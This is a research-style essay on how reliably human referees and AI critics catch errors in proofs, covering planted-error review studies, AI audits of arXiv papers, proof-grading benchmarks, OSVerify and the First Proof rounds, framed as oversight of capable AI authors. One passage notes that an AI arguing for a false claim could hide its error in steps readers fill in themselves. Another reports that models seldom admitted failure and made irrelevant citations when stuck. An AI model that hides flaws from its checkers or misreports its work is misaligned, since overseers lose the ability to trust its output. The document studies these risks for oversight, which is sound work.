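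In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Those who accepted the argument were then shown a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. They usually kept their original verdict, which suggests that they had not simply missed the problem. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

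That is probably right for this argument, though neither result is decisive. People often defend a judgement they have already given, and a written objection is less persuasive than a colleague who can answer back. Applied mathematicians might accept the argument more often because their standards differ or because they have less practice at noticing this kind of gap. The mathematicians who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. Missed errors would produce that pattern too, because someone who has found a problem can point to it, while someone who has found none may have overlooked one.

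Disagreement also seems to depend on the kind of argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. They also regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently, which makes the disagreement less worrying than if it had surprised them.

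The two explanations call for opposite responses in an oversight procedure. If validators miss errors, it helps to use more of them and let any one reject an argument. If each validator has a 50% chance of missing a particular flaw and they read independently, four validators would all miss it about 6% of the time. But if validators differ in their standards, the same rule rejects good work. At the 30% false rejection rate for the sound proof, four validators, also judging independently, would all accept it only 24% of the time.

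When validators' standards differ, it is better to say in advance what an author may assume, and to ask for the missing justification when a validator objects. Most of the disagreements described here would probably have shrunk if the author could have answered a question. An AI author can do that with little effort. If it can fill the gap with a short argument that the validators accept, the dispute was about how much to write down, but if it can't, the validator who objected may have found an error. The same test would be useful when specialists disagree about AI-written proofs of new theorems.

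### The author's reputation

Mathematicians are more willing to fill gaps in an argument for some authors than for others. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said that they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four of them said that they were more likely to assume that a dubious statement was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that if they gave every student the same benefit of the doubt as a colleague, they "would never get done grading".

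Interviews provide only self-reports, and the dispute over skimming is a reason to treat those with caution. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested the effect directly in three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it was attributed to an expert mathematician than when it was anonymous. The researchers explain this by proposing that a name matters only when the reader is already uncertain about the argument's mathematical status.

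That would fit the verdicts on the three clearly flawed arguments, about which no mathematician was in doubt. It is less reassuring when the author is much more capable than the reader, since the reader would be uncertain about more of the steps and the author's reputation would have more influence. However, the experiments measured how persuasive people found an argument, not whether they would have accepted it as a valid proof, so they do not show how often people would accept a flawed proof.

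Trust in an author can also lead to more careful reading. The mathematician who spoke of "trusting the source" said they would assume a colleague's steps were probably correct, then work hard to understand and justify each one. They would be less inclined to work through anything odd in a student's proof. A reader like this might reject fewer sound arguments by capable authors. But a reader determined to find a justification may invent one the author did not have, or settle for one that does not quite work.

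It is reasonable to take the author into account, because a good record is evidence of a high base rate of sound arguments, and the formula for how far to trust an accepted argument already includes that base rate. Reputation becomes a problem when it also affects the verdict. Suppose a validator accepts a doubtful step because the author is usually right. If a supervisor then trusts the argument because the author is usually right and a validator has checked it, the supervisor has counted the author's record twice, and nobody has checked the step.

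## Expert reviewers looking for errors in full papers

The arguments in those experiments were at most about a page long, so nobody had to remember forty pages while checking one step. Full papers are harder to use in a test because there is rarely a complete list of their errors. Medical researchers have addressed this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report.

### Planted errors in medical papers

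In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analyse the largest experiment in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. In it, 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three published trials, one at a time over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors added. Some reviewers dropped out or skipped a paper, so each paper was reviewed by between 418 and 522 people, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

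| Experiment | Reviews returned | Errors counted | Mean number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 | 29% to 33% |

The reviewers' recommendations were better than these figures suggest, but not good. In Baxt's experiment, 8% recommended acceptance, 34% revision and 59% rejection. About two thirds missed that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. The organisers of the *BMJ* trial thought all three papers deserved rejection. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that 24% of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper.

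These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer can stop after finding enough errors to reject a paper. One reviewer described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. They had received a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, without knowing that it was part of an experiment, probably Godlee's. They listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them.

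Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop looking early, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. The error that *BMJ* reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning the trial did not assign people to groups by chance, so the groups may have differed from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

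Godlee's team also tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports helped. Neither changed the number of weaknesses reviewers found. Reviewers who were not shown the names were somewhat less likely to recommend rejection, though this result was only borderline significant. Deference to known authors would have had the opposite effect.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a package to work through at home. On the second paper, which they reviewed after the training, they found about three major errors each, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third, six months after the training, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Training had a larger and longer-lasting effect on recommendations. Of the reviewers with the home package, 92% recommended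 rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the untrained group.

Every paper in the trial was bad, so the experiment could not measure false rejections. The apparent fall in the miss rate, from about 25% to under 10%, may mean that training taught people to recognise bad papers, or only that it taught them to reject more papers. Including a few sound papers would have shown which.

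### How far this applies to mathematics

No comparable experiment with mathematics referees seems to exist, so the medical figures are the best available, but in one respect they overstate how reliably a reviewer would catch a flawed proof. A reviewer who has a 30% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the rest, will notice at least one error 96% of the time if the paper contains nine. If the paper contains only one, the reviewer will miss it 70% of the time, and one error is enough to invalidate a proof. Three such reviewers would all miss it about a third of the time, and more often if most people tend to overlook that kind of error.

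Mathematics should be easier to review in other respects. A medical reviewer cannot see the patients or rerun the trial, whereas a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial also spent an average of just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, thinks certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A referee who spends those weeks ought to find far more than a third of the errors. But referees do not always check every step, as one of Weber and Mejia-Ramos's interviewees admitted.

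Readers may also fail to use the evidence even when all of it is on the page. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions an experiment in which 260 readers looked at a clinical trial report with 39 discrepancies, such as pairs of figures that cannot both be right. They missed 95% of the discrepancies. This is perhaps the medical result closest to mathematics, since a reader could find such errors by comparing parts of the text.

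### Searching mathematics papers for counterexamples

In mathematics, researchers count errors in finished papers, and since 2025 they have used AI to do it. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes one such study in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues took papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems and then search for explicit counterexamples to them.

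| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the wording is literally false | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Most of the edge cases are faults of wording. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested models on randomly chosen conjectures, describes similar cases. The models often noted that a counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and then listed amendments that would fix it. One counterexample was the trivial group (the group with a single element), which the conjecture's authors may have meant to exclude. Without the edge cases, about 36% of the papers in Gehrunger's larger sample had an error and about 6% had a serious one.

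Gehrunger says that a further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity, but doesn't say whether people or a model did this. The omission would matter more if the model had reported gaps in proofs, which people can argue about. A counterexample is usually much easier to settle. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, all of which he checked himself and found to be real. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows him why, he can confirm it in a few minutes.

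The method cannot detect invalid proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. One of the mistakes that Castillo-Ramirez confirmed was of this kind. The proof in a 2023 paper of his own misdescribes certain functions, although the theorem still seems to hold. The 36% of papers in which the model found no counterexample may therefore include many with faulty proofs, as well as some with false theorems.

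Checking every step turns up more errors. *KAPPA* (2026) used language models to rewrite the results of a statistics paper in Lean. The statistics paper had a correction, published by its authors, that listed one error and served as the answer key. The Lean check flagged problems in eight of the paper's twelve results. The researchers reviewed these problems by hand and found that none was in the correction. One proof takes the square root of a quantity that may be negative, and several results omit a necessary assumption. The problems don't affect the paper's main result, but they suggest that authors' corrections are a poor guide to how many errors a paper contains.

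Measured error rates also depend on the checker and on what it counts as an error. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) describes an automated check of more than 65,000 mathematics papers, which flagged 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. The flagged papers include seven by Euler and some of Rivin's own. These rates are much lower than Gehrunger's 36%, most likely because Rivin used an earlier system and a different definition of an error.

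Gehrunger found major errors in 39 of 656 papers, but in only two of 137 in his newer sample. The drop is probably more than chance, though with only two cases the true rate in the newer sample could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that authors now run an AI check and fix what it finds before they post a paper. But more than a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged AI use, and he says a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote. Since a drop could mean either that there are fewer errors or that they are harder to find, a supervisor who sees an AI system's error count fall should not assume that its work has improved. Planting errors in both human-written and AI-written papers would help to separate these explanations.

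### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

The largest check of published mathematics concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that specialists have used for decades. A group is a collection of symmetries, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups, from which all finite groups are built, much as whole numbers are built from primes. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version of the proof, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days under its staff's direction.

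Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems found were misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. Even if each was in a different article, only about one article in fifteen was affected, which seems good for work this difficult. This rate is probably not typical, though, because few results have had so many expert readers.

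The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main components of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, but that its 1986 proof, which had stood for 40 years, depends on an assertion that has counterexamples. One counterexample, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), is PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements from one of the best-known families in the subject. To replace the faulty step, Axiom proved a new theorem with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on Solomon's work from the 1970s.

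*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the smaller errors that a separate project found while formalising part of the classification. Two books on the same theorem misprint the same definition in the same way. A well-known textbook by Huppert states a false version of a theorem of Dickson's, with a factor attached to the wrong one of two conditions. Another book omits a hypothesis from a lemma, but the hypothesis holds where the author uses the lemma. Specialists presumably read the intended version each time without noticing that the printed one was different. This does little harm when readers already know the correct statement, but someone reading a new theorem by a more capable author would have no known version to compare it with.

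### Whether it matters if the theorem is true

Many mathematicians would reply that most errors like these can be fixed and that the theorems usually still hold. Much of the evidence supports this view. The classification still holds, as does the main result of the statistics paper. In Gehrunger's larger sample, minor errors outnumbered major ones by about five to one.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, partly because a "repairable" error can take a great deal of work to fix. When mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, one case, the quasithin groups, was still missing. Aschbacher and Smith filled that gap only in 2004, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. Until then nobody could be certain that a repair existed. Some theorems also have to be abandoned. Some of the flags that Castillo-Ramirez confirmed were counterexamples to published theorems,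 and a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes.

More importantly, the reply depends on how mathematicians choose what to prove. They usually have reasons to believe a theorem before they finish the proof. The theorem holds in the cases they have tried, fits with neighbouring results, and has consequences that look right. Those reasons remain if the proof turns out to have a hole. So when a good mathematician's flawed proof has a true conclusion, it is mostly because the mathematician had other good reasons to believe it.

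The earlier three-line proof shows what happens without such reasons. A reader can fill its gap for 6 but not for 4, because the conclusion is false for 4. Whether an error can be repaired depends largely on whether the conclusion is true, which is usually what the validator is reading the proof to find out.

The difference can be large. In the earlier hypothetical batch where only 5% of arguments are sound, the validator accepts 235 arguments, of which 190 are flawed. If nine in ten of those flawed arguments still have true conclusions, 19 of the 235 accepted conclusions (8%) are false. If only half do, 95 (40%) are false.

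Readers are also more likely to assume a gap can be filled when they trust the author. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's software found a gap in a 1976 proof by Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers of Harvard, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about the gap, and they told him that it made sense and that "Aumann knows this". They may well have been right, but they were judging Aumann himself, and that judgement does not apply to an author whose habits nobody knows.

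An AI system might deserve similar trust. It can test a conjecture on far more cases than a person can, and a system that did this before starting a proof would make mostly repairable errors. But many systems argue for whatever claim a user gives them, and in a debate between two systems, one has to defend a wrong answer. An argument for a false claim must contain an error somewhere, and the best place to hide it would be a step where readers tend to supply the missing reason themselves. One simple precaution is to ask the same system, in a fresh session, to prove the opposite claim. A validator who finds both arguments convincing then knows that at least one is wrong, without having to find the error.

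## Graders marking AI-written proofs, alone and with an AI critic

Most large projects that graded AI-written proofs did so to measure how good the models were, but the grades also show how reliable the graders are. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest, collected 5,062 proofs that six AI models had written for 1,010 competition problems. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level and the rest were for undergraduates. Thirteen judges graded the proofs in four weeks, an average of roughly 430 each, or 15 a day. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or had reached the last stage of their country's selection for it.

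The gap in ability between the judges and the AI was small, and the judges may well have been the more capable. They labelled only 43% of the proofs correct, and they had the official solution whenever one was available. They could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for under 3% of the proofs. They could also decline to grade a proof that seemed too convoluted, so the figures may leave out some of the proofs hardest to check.

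A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least five of the seven marks in a competition, so a proof with small mistakes could still pass. But if a model called a step trivial when it was not obvious, the judge had to assume that the model could not prove it. Mathematicians would give a colleague the benefit of the doubt, though the models' behaviour seems to justify the stricter rule. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004 in over 15 solutions, many of them unrelated to geometry, and always at a point where it appeared to be stuck.

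Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. That estimate counts both missed errors and wrongly rejected proofs. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

Suppose two judges disagree only when one misses a flaw that the other catches, and that they miss flaws independently and at the same rate. Let q be the share of proofs that are flawed and m the miss rate. The two judges then disagree on 2qm(1 − m) of the proofs, which must equal 9.6%, and each judge accepts (1 − q) + qm of them, which must equal 43%. Solving the two equations gives a q of about 62% and an m of about 8%. On these assumptions, about one in eight of the proofs that a judge labels correct is flawed.

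An 8% miss rate is much better than the undergraduates managed on far shorter arguments. But the calculation assumes that judges overlook errors independently, and the true rate will be higher if there are some errors that nearly all judges miss.

### Marks out of seven

In other projects, graders give a mark instead of a verdict. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts mark proofs from zero to seven. An AI model wrote the marking schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in official solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts mark the results.

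| Project | Texts graded | Graders | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062 AI-written proofs | 13 | 90.4% same verdict |
| Ma and colleagues | 435 AI-written proofs | 5 | 87.5% within one mark |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 proofs with planted errors | 2 | 58% same mark, 85% within one |

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, mostly count a proof as correct only if it scores seven, while the Open Proof Corpus accepts a score of five or more. A proof that scores six is therefore usually counted as flawed in the first project and sound in the second, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

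For AI judges, marking schemes seem to matter more for marks than official solutions do for verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight AI judges the official solution, and the judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. But when Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 both a marking scheme and the official solution, its average error fell from 1.7 marks to under one. Without them, o3 was too generous by an average of 0.9 of a mark. A similar test on human judges would show how much they rely on having the answer, which nobody would have when checking a new theorem.

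*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used 272 harder problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs in total. The 48 expert evaluators all had at least some doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and each graded only problems in fields where they had published. Together they spent over 1,000 hours, or roughly 25 minutes per reading if two people read every proof.

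Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled any disagreement. This works well when one of the two notices an error, because the third only has to decide whether the error is real. But if both miss it, they agree, so the third expert never checks the proof.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The researchers gave the same proofs to seven AI judges, all now old models. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max also tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, a surface feature.

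### Human grades as the answer key

Most of these datasets use a human grade as the correct answer, so an AI grader that disagrees with it is automatically counted as wrong. In complex analysis, for example, several AI judges gave lower marks than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted routine steps that the models penalized for not being spelled out. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if the experts had read familiar calculations too quickly and missed some errors.

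The same problem affects IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Human experts graded solutions from 14 AI models, and so did an automatic grader that had the official solutions and marking guidelines. The correlation between the two sets of average marks was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 of Google's internal models, it was 0.87.

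An automatic grader can be good at ranking models and still often misjudge whether a particular proof holds, because averaging over 30 problems hides its mistakes on single proofs. In a separate test, models sorted individual solutions into four grades without any official solution or guidelines, and the best model matched the human grade only 54% of the time.

Luong and colleagues describe two of the automatic grader's failures. One solution inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and the grader missed the error. The inference is invalid because, for example, 5 is at least 3 and at least 4, but 3 is not at least 4. Another solution took an original approach but left a necessary condition out of its main lemma. The human grader gave it six marks out of seven because the condition was easy to supply, while the automatic grader marked the whole solution wrong. The dataset counts this as the automatic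 grader's mistake, but the lemma was false as written, and a strict mathematician might also have sent the proof back.

Wrong labels also limit a grader's measured accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a grader that never makes a mistake will score only 95%. On the Open Proof Corpus, a majority vote over five GPT-5 attempts matched the human label 90.8% of the time. Two human judges matched each other about as often, so the paper's description of such models as human-level judges is fair for these problems. But this figure measures agreement, so neither the model nor the judges were necessarily right 90.8% of the time.

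Luong and colleagues suggest that automatic graders may notice errors that human graders overlook. A re-examination of another dataset, Hard2Verify, indicates how often human graders may miss errors. Mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise labelled every step of the dataset's 200 AI-written solutions and found no error in 42 of them. Nie and colleagues rechecked the labels and concluded that five of those 42 solutions were invalid, which a human expert confirmed. They do not say whether a person or a model first noticed the problems. The resulting rate of 12% is about the same as the one in eight estimated above for the Open Proof Corpus, though with so few cases the match may be luck.

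One of the five concerns a large rectangle cut into smaller ones so that no three of them share a corner. The solution claims that every cut must then run all the way across the large rectangle. A counterexample has one wide rectangle on top and two narrower ones side by side beneath it. The cut between the lower two stops halfway up. Only those two have a corner where it stops, because that point is in the middle of the upper rectangle's bottom edge. The rest of the proof depends on the false claim.

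Nie and colleagues report a clearer case of AI finding what people had missed, though in a research paper rather than in grading. They say their verifier found a mistake in a draft paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had overlooked the mistake.

### Finding an error and confirming one

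Anyone who sees the three rectangles can confirm in seconds that the claim is false, yet expert annotators had passed it. Confirming an error is easier than finding one, because the reader only has to settle a specific question instead of searching the whole text without knowing what to look for. Nie and colleagues built their two-stage verifier, OSVerify, around this difference.

1. *Proposing errors.* A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, unless it is already too small. It lists possible errors in the whole text and in each part, with the full solution always in view.
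2. *Confirming errors.* For each proposed error, a model judges 16 times whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or invalidates the solution. The solution's score is the largest share of "invalidates" votes that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The confirming stage is necessary because a model that searches this hard for errors will also list harmless slips and errors that don't exist. Without this stage, nearly every sound proof might fail.

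The researchers compared the two tasks using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the checker gives a randomly chosen flawed solution a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For named errors, the comparison is between an error that really invalidates a solution and one that is minor or invented. On 94 solutions to research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging named errors.

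This supports the idea that confirming is easier, but the two numbers come from different tests. Whole solutions were scored against human labels, while named errors were scored against the judgments of another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which may share some of the checker's blind spots. The 0.90 also excludes every error that the first stage failed to propose.

The results for the complete system are a better guide, because they use human labels and test whether the system can find errors itself. The researchers allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the sound solutions. On the research-level problems, a vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution caught 36% of the flawed ones, and OSVerify caught 58%. On problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, the vote caught 38% and OSVerify caught 70%. The researchers picked these thresholds using the same solutions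 they tested on, which can overstate a method's accuracy. But with a threshold picked from separate solutions, OSVerify still caught 78% of the flawed Putnam solutions and rejected 4% of the sound ones.

These results all measure models checking proofs, so they don't show how much better people are at confirming errors than at finding them. That difference probably depends on the error, since a counterexample is usually easier to check than a claim that the proof has a gap.

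As mentioned earlier, Nie and colleagues count the solutions that an expert must read for each valid one. With p as the base rate and m and f as the AI verifier's error rates, that number is

1 + (1 − p)m / [p(1 − f)].

Suppose that 5% of solutions are valid and that the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. OSVerify misses 42% of flawed solutions to the research-level problems, so the expert reads 1 + 0.42/0.05 = 9.4 solutions for each valid one. The 1 is the valid solution, and the other 8.4 are flawed solutions that the verifier let through. The expert reads 13.8 solutions with the simple vote, which misses 64% of flawed ones, and 20 with no filter.

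The formula doesn't account for the expert's own mistakes. In this example, 8.4 flawed solutions remain for every valid one after filtering. An expert who misses 8% of flawed solutions will accept about 0.7 of those 8.4, so about 40% of the solutions that pass both checks will be flawed, compared with about 60% without the filter. The real figure could be higher, because flaws that get past an AI verifier may also be the hardest for people to see.

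Naik and colleagues describe two ways models miss errors. Sometimes a model repeats the flawed step and endorses it. At other times it works out a missing argument itself, then passes the proof as if the author had supplied the missing argument. The Seldens described human readers similarly filling gaps without noticing. One prompt that Naik and colleagues tested uses this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is more than trivial. People could try the same thing by writing down everything they had to add.

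No single prompt caught enough of the 140 known errors. The strictest caught 108, while a set of 12 prompts, each telling the model to check in a different way, together caught nearly all of them. But some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of sound proofs, so letting any one prompt reject a proof would discard many sound ones. The same can happen when any one of several human validators can reject a proof.

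### People with a list of suspected errors

After human judges for the Open Proof Corpus had graded several hundred proofs, the organisers began showing them a short summary of each proof and a list of possible problems. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote both, under instructions not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them considerably faster and more accurate at finding errors.

That is encouraging, but it is the judges' own impression, and self-reports can be wrong. The mathematicians who said they skimmed proofs were apparently mistaken about how they read. The judges had also gained practice by the time the lists appeared, so they might have felt faster without them.

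To check whether the lists made judges defer to the model, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This makes heavy deference unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Overall agreement might also hardly change if the lists helped judges catch some errors but led them to overlook others. As a precaution, the researchers still removed the lists from experiments in which o4-mini also chose which proofs the judges would see.

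In an earlier OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to point out mistakes in code that a model had written. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, and for naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also invented bugs, but contractors who worked with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone and caught about as many real ones.

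In that study, people seem to have helped mostly by checking the errors the critic reported and throwing out false alarms. They added little to the number of bugs found. This division of labour works as long as the critic reports the important errors, but catching any it misses depends on how carefully the person is still reading.

### When the critic finds nothing

A proof is more likely to be sound if an AI critic finds no error in it. Suppose that half of the proofs in a batch are sound, and that the critic identifies the fatal error in 80% of the flawed ones and never reports an error that isn't there. When it finds nothing, the chance that the proof is sound rises from 50% to 83%. A reader might naturally relax at that point, but only the reader can catch the flaws the critic missed.

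Using an AI critic can make readers miss more flawed proofs if they check less carefully when it reports no error. Suppose a reader working alone misses 8% of flawed proofs, the critic misses 20%, and the reader always confirms a real error once the critic points it out. If the reader stays just as careful when the critic reports no error, and the two miss errors independently, together they miss only 1.6% of flawed proofs, but they miss 20% if the reader stops checking in those cases. The reader does worse with the critic than alone after missing more than 40% of the flaws that the critic also missed.

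A weaker critic helps only if the reader stays almost as careful as they would be alone. If the critic names only 30% of fatal errors, a reader who misses 8% when working alone would do better without the critic once they miss more than about 11% of the errors it didn't name. A critic would probably miss more errors when the author is much more capable than it is, so the case of a weak critic matters most for oversight. If the critic and the reader tend to overlook the same flaws, the critic adds little even when the reader stays alert.

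In the Open Proof Corpus, the AI critic was meant to report issues in almost every proof. Its instructions limited it to the four most significant issues, but told it to include doubtful ones and said that if it found none, it "probably did not look closely" enough. This avoids giving judges an empty list, which they might read as approval. But a judge who checks only the four places the critic flagged, and dismisses every complaint, may feel that they have checked the whole proof.

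An experiment could directly test whether readers are less likely to find an error when the AI critic fails to flag it. Researchers could plant one serious error in each of a set of proofs and randomly assign readers to see no list from the critic, an empty list, a list of harmless issues, or a list that includes the planted error. They would then compare how often readers found the error with no list and with an empty or harmless one. Having readers record a verdict before they see the list might guard against this effect, but they would lose much of the time that the list was supposed to save.

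## Specialists refereeing AI proofs of unpublished theorems

Olympiad problems have official solutions and use mathematics that every grader knows. First Proof, a project that research mathematicians started in early 2026, is closer to the oversight situation that people worry about. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but not published, AI systems try to solve them, and specialists judge whether the proofs are correct. The project had completed three rounds by October 2026.

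### A proof that OpenAI withdrew

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less, and promised to release their answers on 13 February. Anyone could try the questions. For this first round, they appointed no referees and set no formal grading scheme. They noted that a question can have several correct proofs, so a human expert has to judge each attempt.

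OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and shared its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially believed its attempt at question 2 was likely correct, but that the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other people had led it to believe the attempt was incorrect.

OpenAI did not describe the flaw or say who had checked that attempt beforehand, but it did explain in general terms how it had prepared the attempts. Experts gave feedback on some of them, and the model then expanded or clarified parts of the proofs. ChatGPT helped with verification. For some questions, people chose the best of a few attempts. A specialist, a second AI model, or both may therefore have missed the flaw. Choosing among attempts by eye also favours arguments that look right, including flawed ones.

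Question 2 is about functions on groups of matrices over number systems such as the p-adic numbers, and asks whether a single function works for every member of an infinite family. Few mathematicians outside that area could check an answer. The mistake was still found within a week, but the organisers already had their own correct solution.

On 20 February OpenAI still thought that at least five other attempts had a high chance of being correct. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that, between them, the entrants' AI models solved over half of the ten questions, with varying amounts of human help. But the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI* reports that the organisers found some of the submissions nearly impossible to vet. For the next round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees.

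### The June round

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call an AI model many times to plan, write and check a solution. A team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus built one harness, a team at UCLA built another, and a team at Princeton built the third. Each system had one attempt, 24 hours and no human help, and a solution could be up to 12 pages long. The ETH harness, ProofCouncil, lost one answer to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

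The people who contributed the problems suggested referees, and the organisers recruited 30, three for each problem. They assigned two or three to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Each solution had an animal name, such as Ocelot, so the referees knew that an AI system had written it but not which one. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions, but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then combined the recommendations for each solution into one of four verdicts.

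| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the area could fix the problem that they would not need to see the correction. This is a sensible way to handle the disputes about gaps that arose with short human proofs, because validators can say whether a correction needs checking even if they never agree on how much a proof can leave out.

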